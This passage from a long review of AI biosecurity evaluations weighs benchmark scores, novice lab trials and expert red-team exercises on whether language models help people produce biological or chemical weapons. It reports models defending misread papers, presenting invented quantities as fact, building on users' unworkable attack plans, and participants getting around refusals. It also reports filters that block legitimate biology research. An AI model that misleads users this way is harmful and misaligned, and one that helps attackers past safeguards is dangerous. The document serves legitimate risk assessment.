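| Written troubleshooting | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | Beat experts in mid-2024 |
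| Writing protocols | AISI uses the rubric's pass mark of 5 out of 10 | First feasible protocols in late 2024 |
| Troubleshooting with images | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Beat experts in mid-2025 |

By late 2025, every leading model that AISI tested was better than the experts at written troubleshooting, and the best scored almost 90% higher. In biology, where experts scored 44%, that means a score of about 84%. Such relative leads are hard to compare between tests because the largest possible lead depends on the experts' score. On images, experts scored 64%, so even a perfect score would have been only 56% higher.

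Written troubleshooting was no harder for models than the rest of the biology questions. Their lead over experts was larger on the troubleshooting questions (almost 90%) than on the whole set (up to 60%), and they overtook the experts on both within a few months. Written questions about failed experiments soon stopped separating weaker models from stronger ones, though AISI may have hoped they would do so for years.

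Models took about a year longer to handle troubleshooting questions that include images. Until mid-2025, their answers to these questions were far worse than the advice a PhD student in a relevant laboratory could have given. Images matter more to novices, who may not know what to describe. A novice might not realise that a liquid's cloudiness is worth mentioning, but a photograph will show it. AISI's published scores only cover models released by October 2025, and current models probably do better.

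### The Virology Capabilities Test

Researchers outside AISI were also moving toward tests of wet-lab troubleshooting. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test with 57 virologists. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) describes it as 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, many of them with images. Many of the questions came from problems the virologists had encountered in their own experiments, and the answers are hard to find with a search engine.

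The questions are also hard for virologists. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that experts with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions from their own areas. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 95% of the experts, and even the older GPT-4o outscored 53%. Because the expert average was so low, a model could beat nearly all the experts and still get many questions wrong.

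The low average also makes the test harder to interpret, because these virologists presumably get their experiments to work even though they can answer fewer than one in four of the questions. They can ask a colleague, look again at what went wrong or try something else. Answering such questions on the spot is evidently not essential to doing virology, so a novice who gains a source of good answers hasn't necessarily gained what makes the virologists successful.

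AI Frontiers goes much further, arguing that models with these skills increase biological risk by orders of magnitude because hundreds of millions of people can use them, while only a few hundred virologists have trained in the best programmes. This equates access to a good answer with having the skill.

Ho and Berg, who reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI, are more cautious. They consider the virology test more informative than two other common ones. Many questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of hazardous knowledge, reminded them of a science quiz. ProtocolQA asks models to find errors that its designers put into published protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct version. They think beating experts on the virology test makes it more credible that models could help amateur attackers, though they distrust any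 attempt to infer uplift from multiple-choice questions. A novice with a failed experiment doesn't have a list of answers to choose from, so AISI's open-ended questions are closer to the real situation.

### The objection from weapons programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, two American academics, have studied how state weapons programmes worked in practice. Based on this research, they doubt that information, however good, removes the main obstacles.

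Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best example in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, whose staff had to produce an anthrax weapon that scientists in Russia had designed. They received samples and extensive protocols but couldn't make the weapon until some of the designers came to work with them. It then took three more years to adapt the process to the plant's equipment, the staff's knowledge and local conditions. Production took five years, and the result still differed from the original. Other Soviet projects were slower. According to *Restricted Science*, a drug-resistant strain of plague took 20 years and teams at three institutes.

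She concludes that skill belongs to groups as well as individuals. People build up personal knowledge through years of practice and may not be aware of everything they do that makes an experiment work. Others can learn this knowledge only by working beside them for a long time. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, also emphasises mentors, who teach scientists how a delicate procedure should look and feel. Teams also develop communal knowledge that no member fully has and that tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Some knowledge lies in how an organisation arranges its work. This is a particular problem for secret programmes because measures to avoid detection make it harder for people to learn from each other.

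She uses "communal knowledge" to mean knowledge that a particular team creates by working together. Sandbrink's communal knowledge is different, because a model could learn much of it from the literature of several fields. If nobody wrote the team's knowledge down, a model can't have learned it, even if the model answers every virology question correctly.

Vogel says in *AI and bio threat assessments* that AI systems used to detect weapons programmes aren't useful for evaluating the tacit side of weapons work, because they work with data that people can quantify or codify. The same limit would presumably apply to a model advising an attacker. Vogel thinks AI could become a concern for weapons development, but that this is a distant possibility.

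Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also objects that AI-generated protocols and troubleshooting advice can contain critical errors that a novice wouldn't recognise. Correct advice can fail too, because a protocol that works in one laboratory may need changes in another with different water, equipment or materials. Experts can interpret the advice better, although they still have to test it. This supports the case for putting expert uplift first.

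This argument may apply less to chemical weapons. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, an article on synthetic biology and its misuse, cites a study of Aum Shinrikyo which found that making biological weapons seems to take more tacit knowledge than making chemical ones, while chemists may be able to work from documents. Other researchers disagree and find tacit knowledge everywhere in science. Collins, for example, has argued that people need it even to use a bread machine that comes with a manual.

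### How much of a mentor's job a chatbot can do

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reply that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, which shows that a determined individual can do difficult laboratory work outside an institution. But this case won't persuade anyone who thinks biology depends more on tacit knowledge than chemistry does.

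The scientists who visited Stepnogorsk presumably watched the local staff, noticed what was going wrong, suggested changes and checked the results. A chatbot that can interpret photographs can do some of this at any hour. It can ask what equipment someone has, adjust its advice and look at the next photograph. That partly answers the point about local conditions, because the advice can vary between laboratories. However, a chatbot can't watch someone's hands or notice a mistake that the person neither mentions nor photographs.

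Ho and Berg, like Sandbrink, point out that tacit knowledge isn't all physical. The expert virologists whose views they considered didn't seem to regard physical skill as much more important than other obstacles. So a high score on practical questions should worry even someone who believes tacit knowledge is the main barrier, though less than a success in a laboratory would.

Stepnogorsk is also an imperfect guide to what a novice would face. The plant had to manufacture a weapon on an industrial scale, which a lone attacker with a contagious agent would not need to do, but its staff had training, equipment and samples that a novice would lack. The five years they took are therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the time a novice would need.

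Whether novices could cope with bad advice depends on whether they can see that it has failed. Suppose that an experiment runs into five problems, and treat AISI's score of about 84% as the chance that a model's advice on any one of them is right, which is only a rough reading of it. The chance that all five answers are right is then:

**0.84⁵ ≈ 42%**

If the novice notices whenever a suggestion hasn't worked and asks once more, and the second answer is as likely to be right as the first, the chance of solving each problem rises to about 97%, and the chance of solving all five to 88%. A novice who can't tell good advice from bad could therefore still make a lot of progress by trying it.

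Asking a model for help after each failed experiment works only if the novice can recognise the failure and the model doesn't repeat its mistakes. Some failed experiments look like successes, so the novice has no reason to ask again. Each attempt also takes time and materials. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* calls the transition to the physical world a "significant pinch point" because repeated testing is unavoidable there. Novices must also be able to carry out the advice. In one randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, novices with access to models completed a set of laboratory tasks no more often than those with only the internet.

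### What a question set can test

Troubleshooting involves several abilities, and question sets reach only some of them.

| Ability | Can a question set test it? |
|---|---|
| Knowing what a procedure requires | Yes |
| Putting the steps into a workable plan | Yes, though marking the plans is difficult |
| Explaining a failure from a description or photograph | Yes |
| Noticing a problem and deciding what to ask | No, because the question's writer has already done this |
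| Recognising bad advice | Only if people, not just models, take part |
| Handling materials and equipment | No |
| Recovering from repeated failures over weeks | Hardly at all |

Test questions with images already include the right photograph, but a novice might photograph the wrong dish, or see nothing unusual and never ask. Taking questions from real conversations, as AISI has proposed, would preserve novices' vagueness and mistakes, but the questions would still come only from people who had noticed a problem.

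Researchers could test, without a laboratory, whether novices recognise bad advice. They could show novices and experts a mixture of sound and faulty answers and count how many faulty ones each group accepted. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection would be much stronger if novices accepted nearly all the faulty answers and experts rejected most of them, and weaker if experts did little better than novices.

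Developers have started to state these limits. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an AI model's results on the second version of the virology test, released in July 2026. It says that the test doesn't directly measure whether someone succeeds in the laboratory or how much a model's help improves their performance. Beam's developers used only the 107 questions without images. On AISI's tests, models took about a year longer to beat experts on questions with images than on text-only questions, so a text-only score omits the questions that were harder for models and closer to what a novice sees in the laboratory.

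Testing physical skill and recovery from repeated failure requires people in a laboratory. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants researchers to observe scientists who already use AI in their experiments and record what goes wrong and how the scientists fix it. That would show how well troubleshooting advice works with real equipment, but only for people who already know how to use it.

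## What trials with novices have found

AI models have made novices much better at writing plans and answering questions, but the largest laboratory trial found no clear improvement in how many novices finished its tasks.

### Writing a protocol

The AI Security Institute compared how well non-experts with and without a model wrote protocols for viral recovery, which broadly means producing a virus in a laboratory from its genetic material. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Even the lower end of this interval, which is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, is a clear benefit.

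Odds are not the same as chances, and it is easy to misread the result as "nearly five times as likely". The odds of success are:

**odds = chance of success ÷ chance of failure**

If 10% of the people with only the internet wrote a feasible protocol, their odds would be 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or 0.11. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 0.52, which correspond to a chance of 0.52 ÷ 1.52, or about 34%. The table repeats the calculation for other starting percentages.

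| Success with the internet alone (assumed) | Success with a model | Range from the interval | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 3–7% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 24–47% | 3.4 |
| 30% | 67% | 55–77% | 2.2 |
| 60% | 88% | 81–92% | 1.5 |

"Nearly five times as likely" is roughly accurate only if very few people succeed without a model. If 30% succeed without one, the claim can't be true, because the success rate with a model would be 141%.

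AISI's chapter on chemistry and biology doesn't give the success rate of the group without a model, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest to the truth. This matters because almost everyone with a model still fails in the top row, while two thirds succeed in the third.

The chapter doesn't give the number of participants either. If the two groups were equal in size and each protocol counted as a separate result, an interval this narrow would need at least about 130 protocols per group, so the finding is unlikely to be due to chance. There may have been fewer participants than protocols if some people wrote several.

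A more serious limitation is that a model can write a protocol by itself. A participant could have asked for one, pasted in the answer and understood little of it. That still counts as uplift, since the person ends up with a usable plan, but it doesn't show that they could carry it out.

### Answering hard biology questions

In the Scale and SecureBio study mentioned earlier, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices a wider range of written and computer-based tasks. The eight sets of tasks ranged from multiple-choice questions to programming problems and a virology design exercise that could take up to 13 hours. Novices in the AI condition could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

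The researchers counted people as novices if they had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people from outside the sciences, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered the question sets over two months. They alternated between working with and without models, so the researchers could compare each person's results in the two conditions. Another 47 people with STEM backgrounds and programming experience did the longer computing tasks, usually one task each, either with a model or without one. The limit on experience was a little loose, as one participant mentioned drawing on past wet-lab work in notes on a question answered without a model.

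Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times "more accurate", with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, so it needs the same caution as AISI's figure. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4, from about 5% to just over 17%.

The 5% baseline was close to what guessing would achieve on some questions. Questions in several of the tests list four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Tossing a coin for each statement would produce a correct answer about 6% of the time with four statements and about 0.1% of the time with ten. The internet alone seems to have helped these novices very little.

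Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with models, while experts scored 22%. On a test about working with human pathogens, novices scored 10% with the internet and 41% with models, while experts scored 31%. Experts scored higher on molecular biology techniques, at 33% compared with 25% for novices with models.

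The comparison favours the novices, who had up to an hour and a half on these three tests, while experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The result is still striking, because extra time hardly seems to have helped the novices without models. But it shows only that a novice with a model and more time can outscore an expert on a written test, not that the novice has matched the expert's overall ability.

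Novices also remained poor judges of their own answers. When they said they were 100% confident, their accuracy averaged about 45% with models and 35% without, so models improved their judgement somewhat. In a laboratory, such overconfidence could waste weeks. This finding supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's worry that novices can't recognise bad advice, though these participants ran no experiments that could have shown them an answer was wrong.

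Most participants who had models tried to verify the models' answers, but this may not have helped much. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score better. A novice who overrules a model often replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and models working alone often outscored the novices using them.

The main exception to the uplift was the virology design exercise, on which novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the hardest part of the task, which was finding it. If so, models help novices partly by finding the right sources, and a novice who gets the right paper another way gains less. One task with about 15 participants is too little evidence to settle this, particularly since the researchers accidentally left a section out of the instructions for one part.

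Safeguards seem to have been a minor obstacle. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. This is a rough measure, because an AI system coded the participants' written comments, and anyone who mentioned no difficulty was counted as having had none. The AI system also coded 22% of participants in the condition without models as mentioning model refusals, although they had no model that could refuse a request.

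### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest published trial of novices doing physical laboratory work. Researchers from Active Site, a group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025 with 153 participants. They excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four fifths of the participants were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects, so many were closer to the science graduate discussed earlier than to a complete beginner.

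The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each person had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, but with harmless materials that didn't combine into anything dangerous.

The researchers gave participants a goal for each task but no protocol. Their only training was safety training and a four-hour course on using AI. Participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The AI models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

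The main measure was whether someone completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with access to models completed all three, as did five people without. The table's percentages for single tasks are calculated from the differences and ratios the researchers report. The odds ratios allow comparison with the trials on paper.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Odds ratio |
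|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.3 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.8 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.8 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.7 |
| Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 7% | 10% | 1.6 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The gap in growing cells came closest. If models had no effect, a gap at least that large in their favour would appear about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, this gap was slightly wider (80% against 63%) and was statistically significant. However, the researchers tested several tasks, which makes it more likely that one would reach significance by chance.

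The trial had less statistical power to detect a real effect than its designers intended. They had assumed that 19% of people without models and 40% of those with them would complete the core tasks. Specialists and superforecasters, asked separately, predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

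Even so, an effect as large as the one AISI found for protocols would probably have been visible. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 from a starting rate of 6.6% would have given a success rate of about 25%, or 19 people, but only four succeeded.

Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, described a scenario in which a future system raised STEM graduates' success in the laboratory by 10 percentage points within three months. The trial's interval for the core tasks runs from 9.9 points worse to 6.9 points better, so the models of mid-2025 had probably not reached that level. The trial was a somewhat different test, since participants had two months and most hadn't graduated.

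After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a single typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Some benefit is therefore more likely than not, but the data are also consistent with no benefit or a slight reduction in success. The estimate for completing all three core tasks was 1.3, with a similarly wide interval.

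### How far the novices got

Counting only finished tasks treats someone who fails at the last step the same as someone who never started, so the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of people with models than without them completed the step. The exception was the last step in assembling DNA. The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

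The "21 out of 22" result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a small early lead shows up again at each later step. The pattern still suggests that models helped people get started, which is of some use to a novice who would otherwise give up.

Models also seem to have saved time on growing cells. Half the people with models had succeeded by about day 31, compared with day 45 for those without. If models sped up an entire project by the same proportion, about 45% more would-be attackers would still be trying at the end, based on Righetti's estimate of how quickly they give up. That assumption is generous because the trial found no clear time savings on the harder core tasks.

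The participants' records suggest why models helped with one task and not another. Growing cells mostly requires following a procedure carefully, and models gave people usable step-by-step instructions. Assembling DNA requires choosing the right fragments and analysing sequences, and models often got these wrong. People with models first requested materials sooner than those without, but were no quicker to request the right ones.

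Novices in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show how to hold a flask or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text. Between the second and eighth weeks, novices with access to models came to think less of the models' help, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped.

The researchers found no group of participants that gained more from AI than others, but they could only check this for growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. Previous experience of biology made no detectable difference to the benefit from AI. This doesn't settle whether intermediate actors gain most, because the trial excluded anyone with real laboratory experience and so couldn't show how much a technician would gain.

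### A small trial at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, similar trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, none of whom had worked in a wet lab. Five had the internet, and the other five had both the internet and o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The three-day task was a common exercise in making bacteria produce a harmless protein. Anyone who failed could try once more.

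| | Internet only (5 people) | Internet and o1 (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished after up to two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 2 | 3 |

The group with the model did better on every measure, but each difference is only one or two people. If the model had made no difference and four of the ten were going to finish at the first attempt anyway, a split at least this favourable to the AI group would happen about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who were stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to word a question to the model. This help probably made the groups' results more alike, and it means no participant's success shows what a novice could do alone.

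Romero-Severson and colleagues mainly wanted to learn how to run such a study, and some of their observations are more useful than the scores. In preparatory sessions, volunteers using a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. An experienced scientist would immediately ignore this, but it confused the volunteers, who didn't know what the equipment should look like.

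The problem seemed to disappear when the researchers switched to o1, although some participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. The researchers suggest that models could refuse to give specific instructions for common laboratory equipment, to hinder untrained attackers. But this would also inconvenience students, and an attacker could look up the manual instead.

They concluded that their task was too easy to separate the groups, because most people without AI could more or less do it. The Active Site trial's core tasks were too hard, and nearly everyone failed them. A trial is most informative when a fair number of people succeed without AI and a fair number fail, but researchers have to guess the right difficulty before they start. Specialists misjudged the difficulty of the Active Site trial, expecting growing cells to be harder than it was and the other core tasks to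 be easier.

### AISI's heavier users

AISI's own laboratory studies appear to show that models can help novices more than the other trials suggest. AISI reports that novices succeeded at hard wet-lab tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. In its short statement, AISI doesn't name the tasks or say how many people took part, but it hopes to publish more of these results.

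Success with a model isn't evidence of uplift unless people without one do worse. More than half the novices in the Active Site trial learned to grow cells using only the internet, and five completed all the core tasks that way. AISI may well have had a comparison group, but its statement includes no result for one.

The link between use and success is also hard to interpret, because participants chose how much to use the model. Suppose the model is useless and success depends only on persistence, with persistent people succeeding 60% of the time and others 20% (these numbers are invented). If persistent people also ask the model more questions, heavier users will tend to succeed more often even though the model didn't help them.

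| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent people | 40 | 10 |
| Less persistent people | 10 | 40 |
| Expected successes | 26 out of 50 | 14 out of 50 |

Heavy users succeed almost twice as often as light users, even though the model doesn't help them. General ability could have the same effect as persistence. In the Active Site trial, people who did better on a pattern-reasoning test were considerably more likely to succeed at growing cells, with or without a model.

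Success could also lead to more use of the model, because people whose experiments are going well reach later steps and have more to ask about, while those who give up early stop sending messages. But if people ask for help mainly when they are in trouble, the link between use and success would understate how useful the model was.

The Active Site researchers found no clear link between model use and success at growing cells, the only task for which they checked. This doesn't contradict AISI's findings, because the Active Site estimate leaned towards heavier users doing better, and its interval was wide enough to include both a large benefit and a modest disadvantage. AISI's tasks may also have been ones where a model helps more.

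Researchers could test the effect of heavier use by giving every participant a model and giving a randomly chosen half thorough training and regular reminders to consult it. If that half succeeded more often, persistence couldn't explain the difference, because both halves would contain similar numbers of persistent people.

### Why the bench results are weaker

Neither the age of the models nor their safeguards explain the gap between written and laboratory results. Zhang and colleagues and the Active Site researchers used models of much the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The laboratory group was the one whose models lacked the usual filters.

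Some of the gap arises because laboratory work takes manual skill, whereas a model can supply the finished product for a written task. But lack of manual skill can't be the whole explanation, because choosing materials for the DNA task took knowledge, and models didn't help people make the right choice any sooner there either. A written test may contain few problems of that kind, or may give partial credit for a plan with one wrong item, whereas one wrong fragment ruins the DNA.

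The length of a trial also matters. The laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, which is long enough for a person with only the internet to watch videos, make mistakes and learn from them, so some of the advantage of having a model may wear off. A novice with an hour and a half to answer a question doesn't have time for this, which would make models look more useful in short trials than in long ones. However, some of the people whom models had helped to reach later steps in the laboratory trial might have finished with a few more weeks.

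The users' skill with AI probably contributed too. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study had experience of testing models or writing prompts. In the laboratory trial, use ranged from almost none to very heavy, and 40% of participants with access to a model never uploaded a photograph to it. They left a lot of help unused, given that models were starting to do well on AISI's questions with images. People who set out to misuse a model might put more effort into using it, and so might ordinary users once they are more familiar with AI.

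The laboratory trial was unrealistic in ways that could have biased its results in either direction. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made the task much easier than an attack. They also couldn't post questions on forums or ask anyone for advice. A real novice without AI could do both, so the trial may have understated how useful the internet is.

Low statistical power is a reason to be cautious about the laboratory results, but it explains only part of the gap. Models could have doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, but the trial's results make a fourfold or fivefold increase hard to believe for those models and users.

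Newer models could change this result without improving anyone's manual skill. The Active Site researchers note that later systems designed for biology make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences. In their trial, 14 of the 77 people with models produced the harmless virus using DNA supplied by the staff, but only four of them also completed the other core tasks. If a better model had helped everyone complete the DNA task, up to 14 people (18%) could have completed the sequence, almost three times the rate among people who had only the internet.

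## What tests with trained scientists have found

Trained scientists can already work in a laboratory, so a model doesn't have to make up for a lack of practice, as it does with novices. Yet researchers have mostly tested these scientists on paper, by asking them to write plans or judge a model's answers. In these tests, models seem to have saved experts time and reduced their mistakes, but the plans still contained errors that would have caused them to fail.

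### Experts and students in the same study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early test of GPT-4 with both experts and novices. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Participants had up to five hours for five written tasks, which covered the stages from choosing an agent to releasing it. Each task concerned a different agent, so nobody could combine the answers into one plan.

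Specialists scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model.

| | With GPT-4 | Without | Gain in accuracy | Gain in completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 25 | 25 | 0.88 points | 0.82 points |
| Students | 25 | 25 | 0.25 points | 0.41 points |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. A difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison. Neither group saved time by using the model.

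OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Walsh (2024) replied in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that this conclusion may overstate the results. "At most" is indeed hard to defend because a study with 25 people in each group could detect only very large effects and might easily have missed a moderate one.

The experts gained more than the students, but this is uncertain support for putting expert uplift first because the two groups worked under different conditions. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions and tended to give longer answers. The students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. However, about half the students used language models every day and very few of the experts did, which should have favoured the students. OpenAI warned against comparing the two groups, partly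 because its students were more educated and experienced than it had intended.

### A protocol with 18 ways to fail

Anthropic's trials in 2026 used far more capable models. In one, reported in April, biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the procedure.

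| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

Another six biologists had only the internet, and Anthropic reports that those with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols. The comparison between models is less certain. Biologists with Opus 4.6 did worse than an earlier group with the older Opus 4.5, who had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours. If different conditions or participants can explain one extra failure, they might also explain part of Mythos Preview's lead.

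No one produced a complete protocol, and even the best one contained two critical failures. A lower average is only a first step towards a protocol that works. If all 18 failures were equally likely and independent, the chance of avoiding every one would be:

**chance of no critical failures = (1 − average failures ÷ 18)¹⁸**

This gives about 0.03% for an average of 6.6 failures and 0.7% for 4.3. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average below 1.8 would be notable, but even 1.8 gives only about 15%. These figures are rough because the real failures aren't independent, but they explain how a model can make experts' plans much better without yet producing one that would work. The calculation also treats the protocol as final, although an expert could find and correct some errors in the laboratory, which a 16-hour writing exercise doesn't allow.

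Working alone as an agent, Mythos Preview did about as well as biologists who were using it, so the biologists' training seems to have added little to the written protocol. A novice might have obtained much the same document. The biologists' training would matter more in carrying out the instructions.

In a second trial, ten biologists with Mythos Preview spent up to 16 hours planning a catastrophic attack. Graders found technical gaps in even the best plans, and noted that the model sometimes built on a participant's unworkable idea instead of pointing out its flaws. Specialists in virology and weapons defence did better with the same model, and could usually reach a plan they themselves judged largely feasible. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear whether they needed the model to do this.

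Most of these specialists rated the model as saving meaningful time, but only two of the biologists compared it to consulting a knowledgeable colleague. Several thought it helped most with subjects they knew least about. One pointed out that this might be an illusion, because people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field. This objection matters for specialists from adjacent fields, because a model might help them most but also mislead them most easily.

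### Generalists against specialists

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 described a defensive exercise that Anthropic considered its strongest evidence of expert-level help. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with a person skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams produced better and more feasible plans than all three specialist teams.

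Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. The average estimate implies that the teams worked about 36 times as fast with AI (72.5 ÷ 2 working days), or 18 times if the graders were counting one person's time. No team did the exercise without AI, so the speedup was not measured directly.

Anthropic suggests that access to Mythos 5 cancelled out the specialists' advantage. This is plausible, but the specialists may have had little advantage on this task to begin with. With only six teams, a modest advantage could also have gone unnoticed. If the specialists and generalists were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The skill of each biologist's partner could also have affected the results.

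Anthropic also asked five teams to plan a catastrophic biological attack using Mythos 5. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models, much like the mixed teams in RAND's study. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages. They reported the least at acquisition and production, and many specialists expect attackers to fail at production. Graders who examined the plans closely found critical gaps in every one.

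A separate trial covered chemistry, where there is much less evidence. Seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reported that those with the model did significantly better and rated its help as moderate. Their plans looked plausible on paper but depended on untested physics, and the model couldn't solve the problems of working at a larger scale. It also made arithmetic errors and presented invented quantities as confidently as ones it had looked up.

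Anthropic calls these chemists "non-experts", apparently because they had no experience with weapons, although they had spent years training in chemistry. Readers might therefore mistake the finding that Mythos 5 gave non-experts significant uplift in chemistry for a finding about beginners.

### Anthropic's warning about well-resourced attackers

Anthropic judged overall in June that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It thought the model could probably speed up expert teams trying to develop new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. But it decided that the model fell short of its upper threshold, CB-2, because the model was weak at original ideas and at recovering from serious mistakes. The model sometimes carried on with a plan after pointing out a flaw in it. Anthropic said this decision was much less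 clear than those for earlier models.

The warning is an informed judgement, and no trial measured the effect directly. The participants were small teams working for a day or two, while a well-resourced programme would have laboratories, staff and months to correct its errors. Anthropic couldn't test whether the biological designs would work. It expects models to do worse in ordinary use than in tests, though a well-resourced team is more likely than a novice to have the scientific and AI skills needed to get the most out of a model.

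In September, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Mythos 5.1, again deciding that the model hadn't reached CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, observes that this decision rests mostly on weaknesses that people found in manual tests. Such weaknesses can be hard to measure consistently, and a model might overcome them with better prompting or another year of development.

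Most scientists can't use Mythos 5 in the form that Anthropic tested. The public version, Claude Fable 5, uses the same underlying model but passes many biological requests to a less capable one. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, but that these restrictions make it unusable for professional biology research for now. The restrictions therefore already hinder honest scientists, as critics of strict filters worry they will.

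### SecureBio's conversations with GPT-5.5

In April 2026, SecureBio tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. Three SecureBio scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours questioning the models. OpenAI had turned off its external filter for biological content, but the models could still refuse requests. They usually did so by replacing practical instructions with general advice.

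SecureBio thought that general answers without the details would probably limit uplift for novices but might still help experienced people. A general answer can tell an expert which part of a project is likely to cause trouble, or which design tool to try, and the expert can supply the missing details, which are the main problem for a novice. Refusals that remove only the details may therefore protect better against novices than against experts, even when they work as intended.

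The models also did well on open-ended scientific questions. Given a set of samples and a research aim, one model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched an unpublished study known to the scientist questioning it. However, it sometimes misread papers and defended its mistakes until the scientist pointed them out.

SecureBio concluded that the models' potential to help expert actors with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern. It didn't run a controlled trial, so this is the opinion of three well-qualified people. It also didn't estimate how much faster or better an expert could plan with the models' help, or systematically test how easily a determined user could overcome the models' refusals.

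### What ABC-Bench compared

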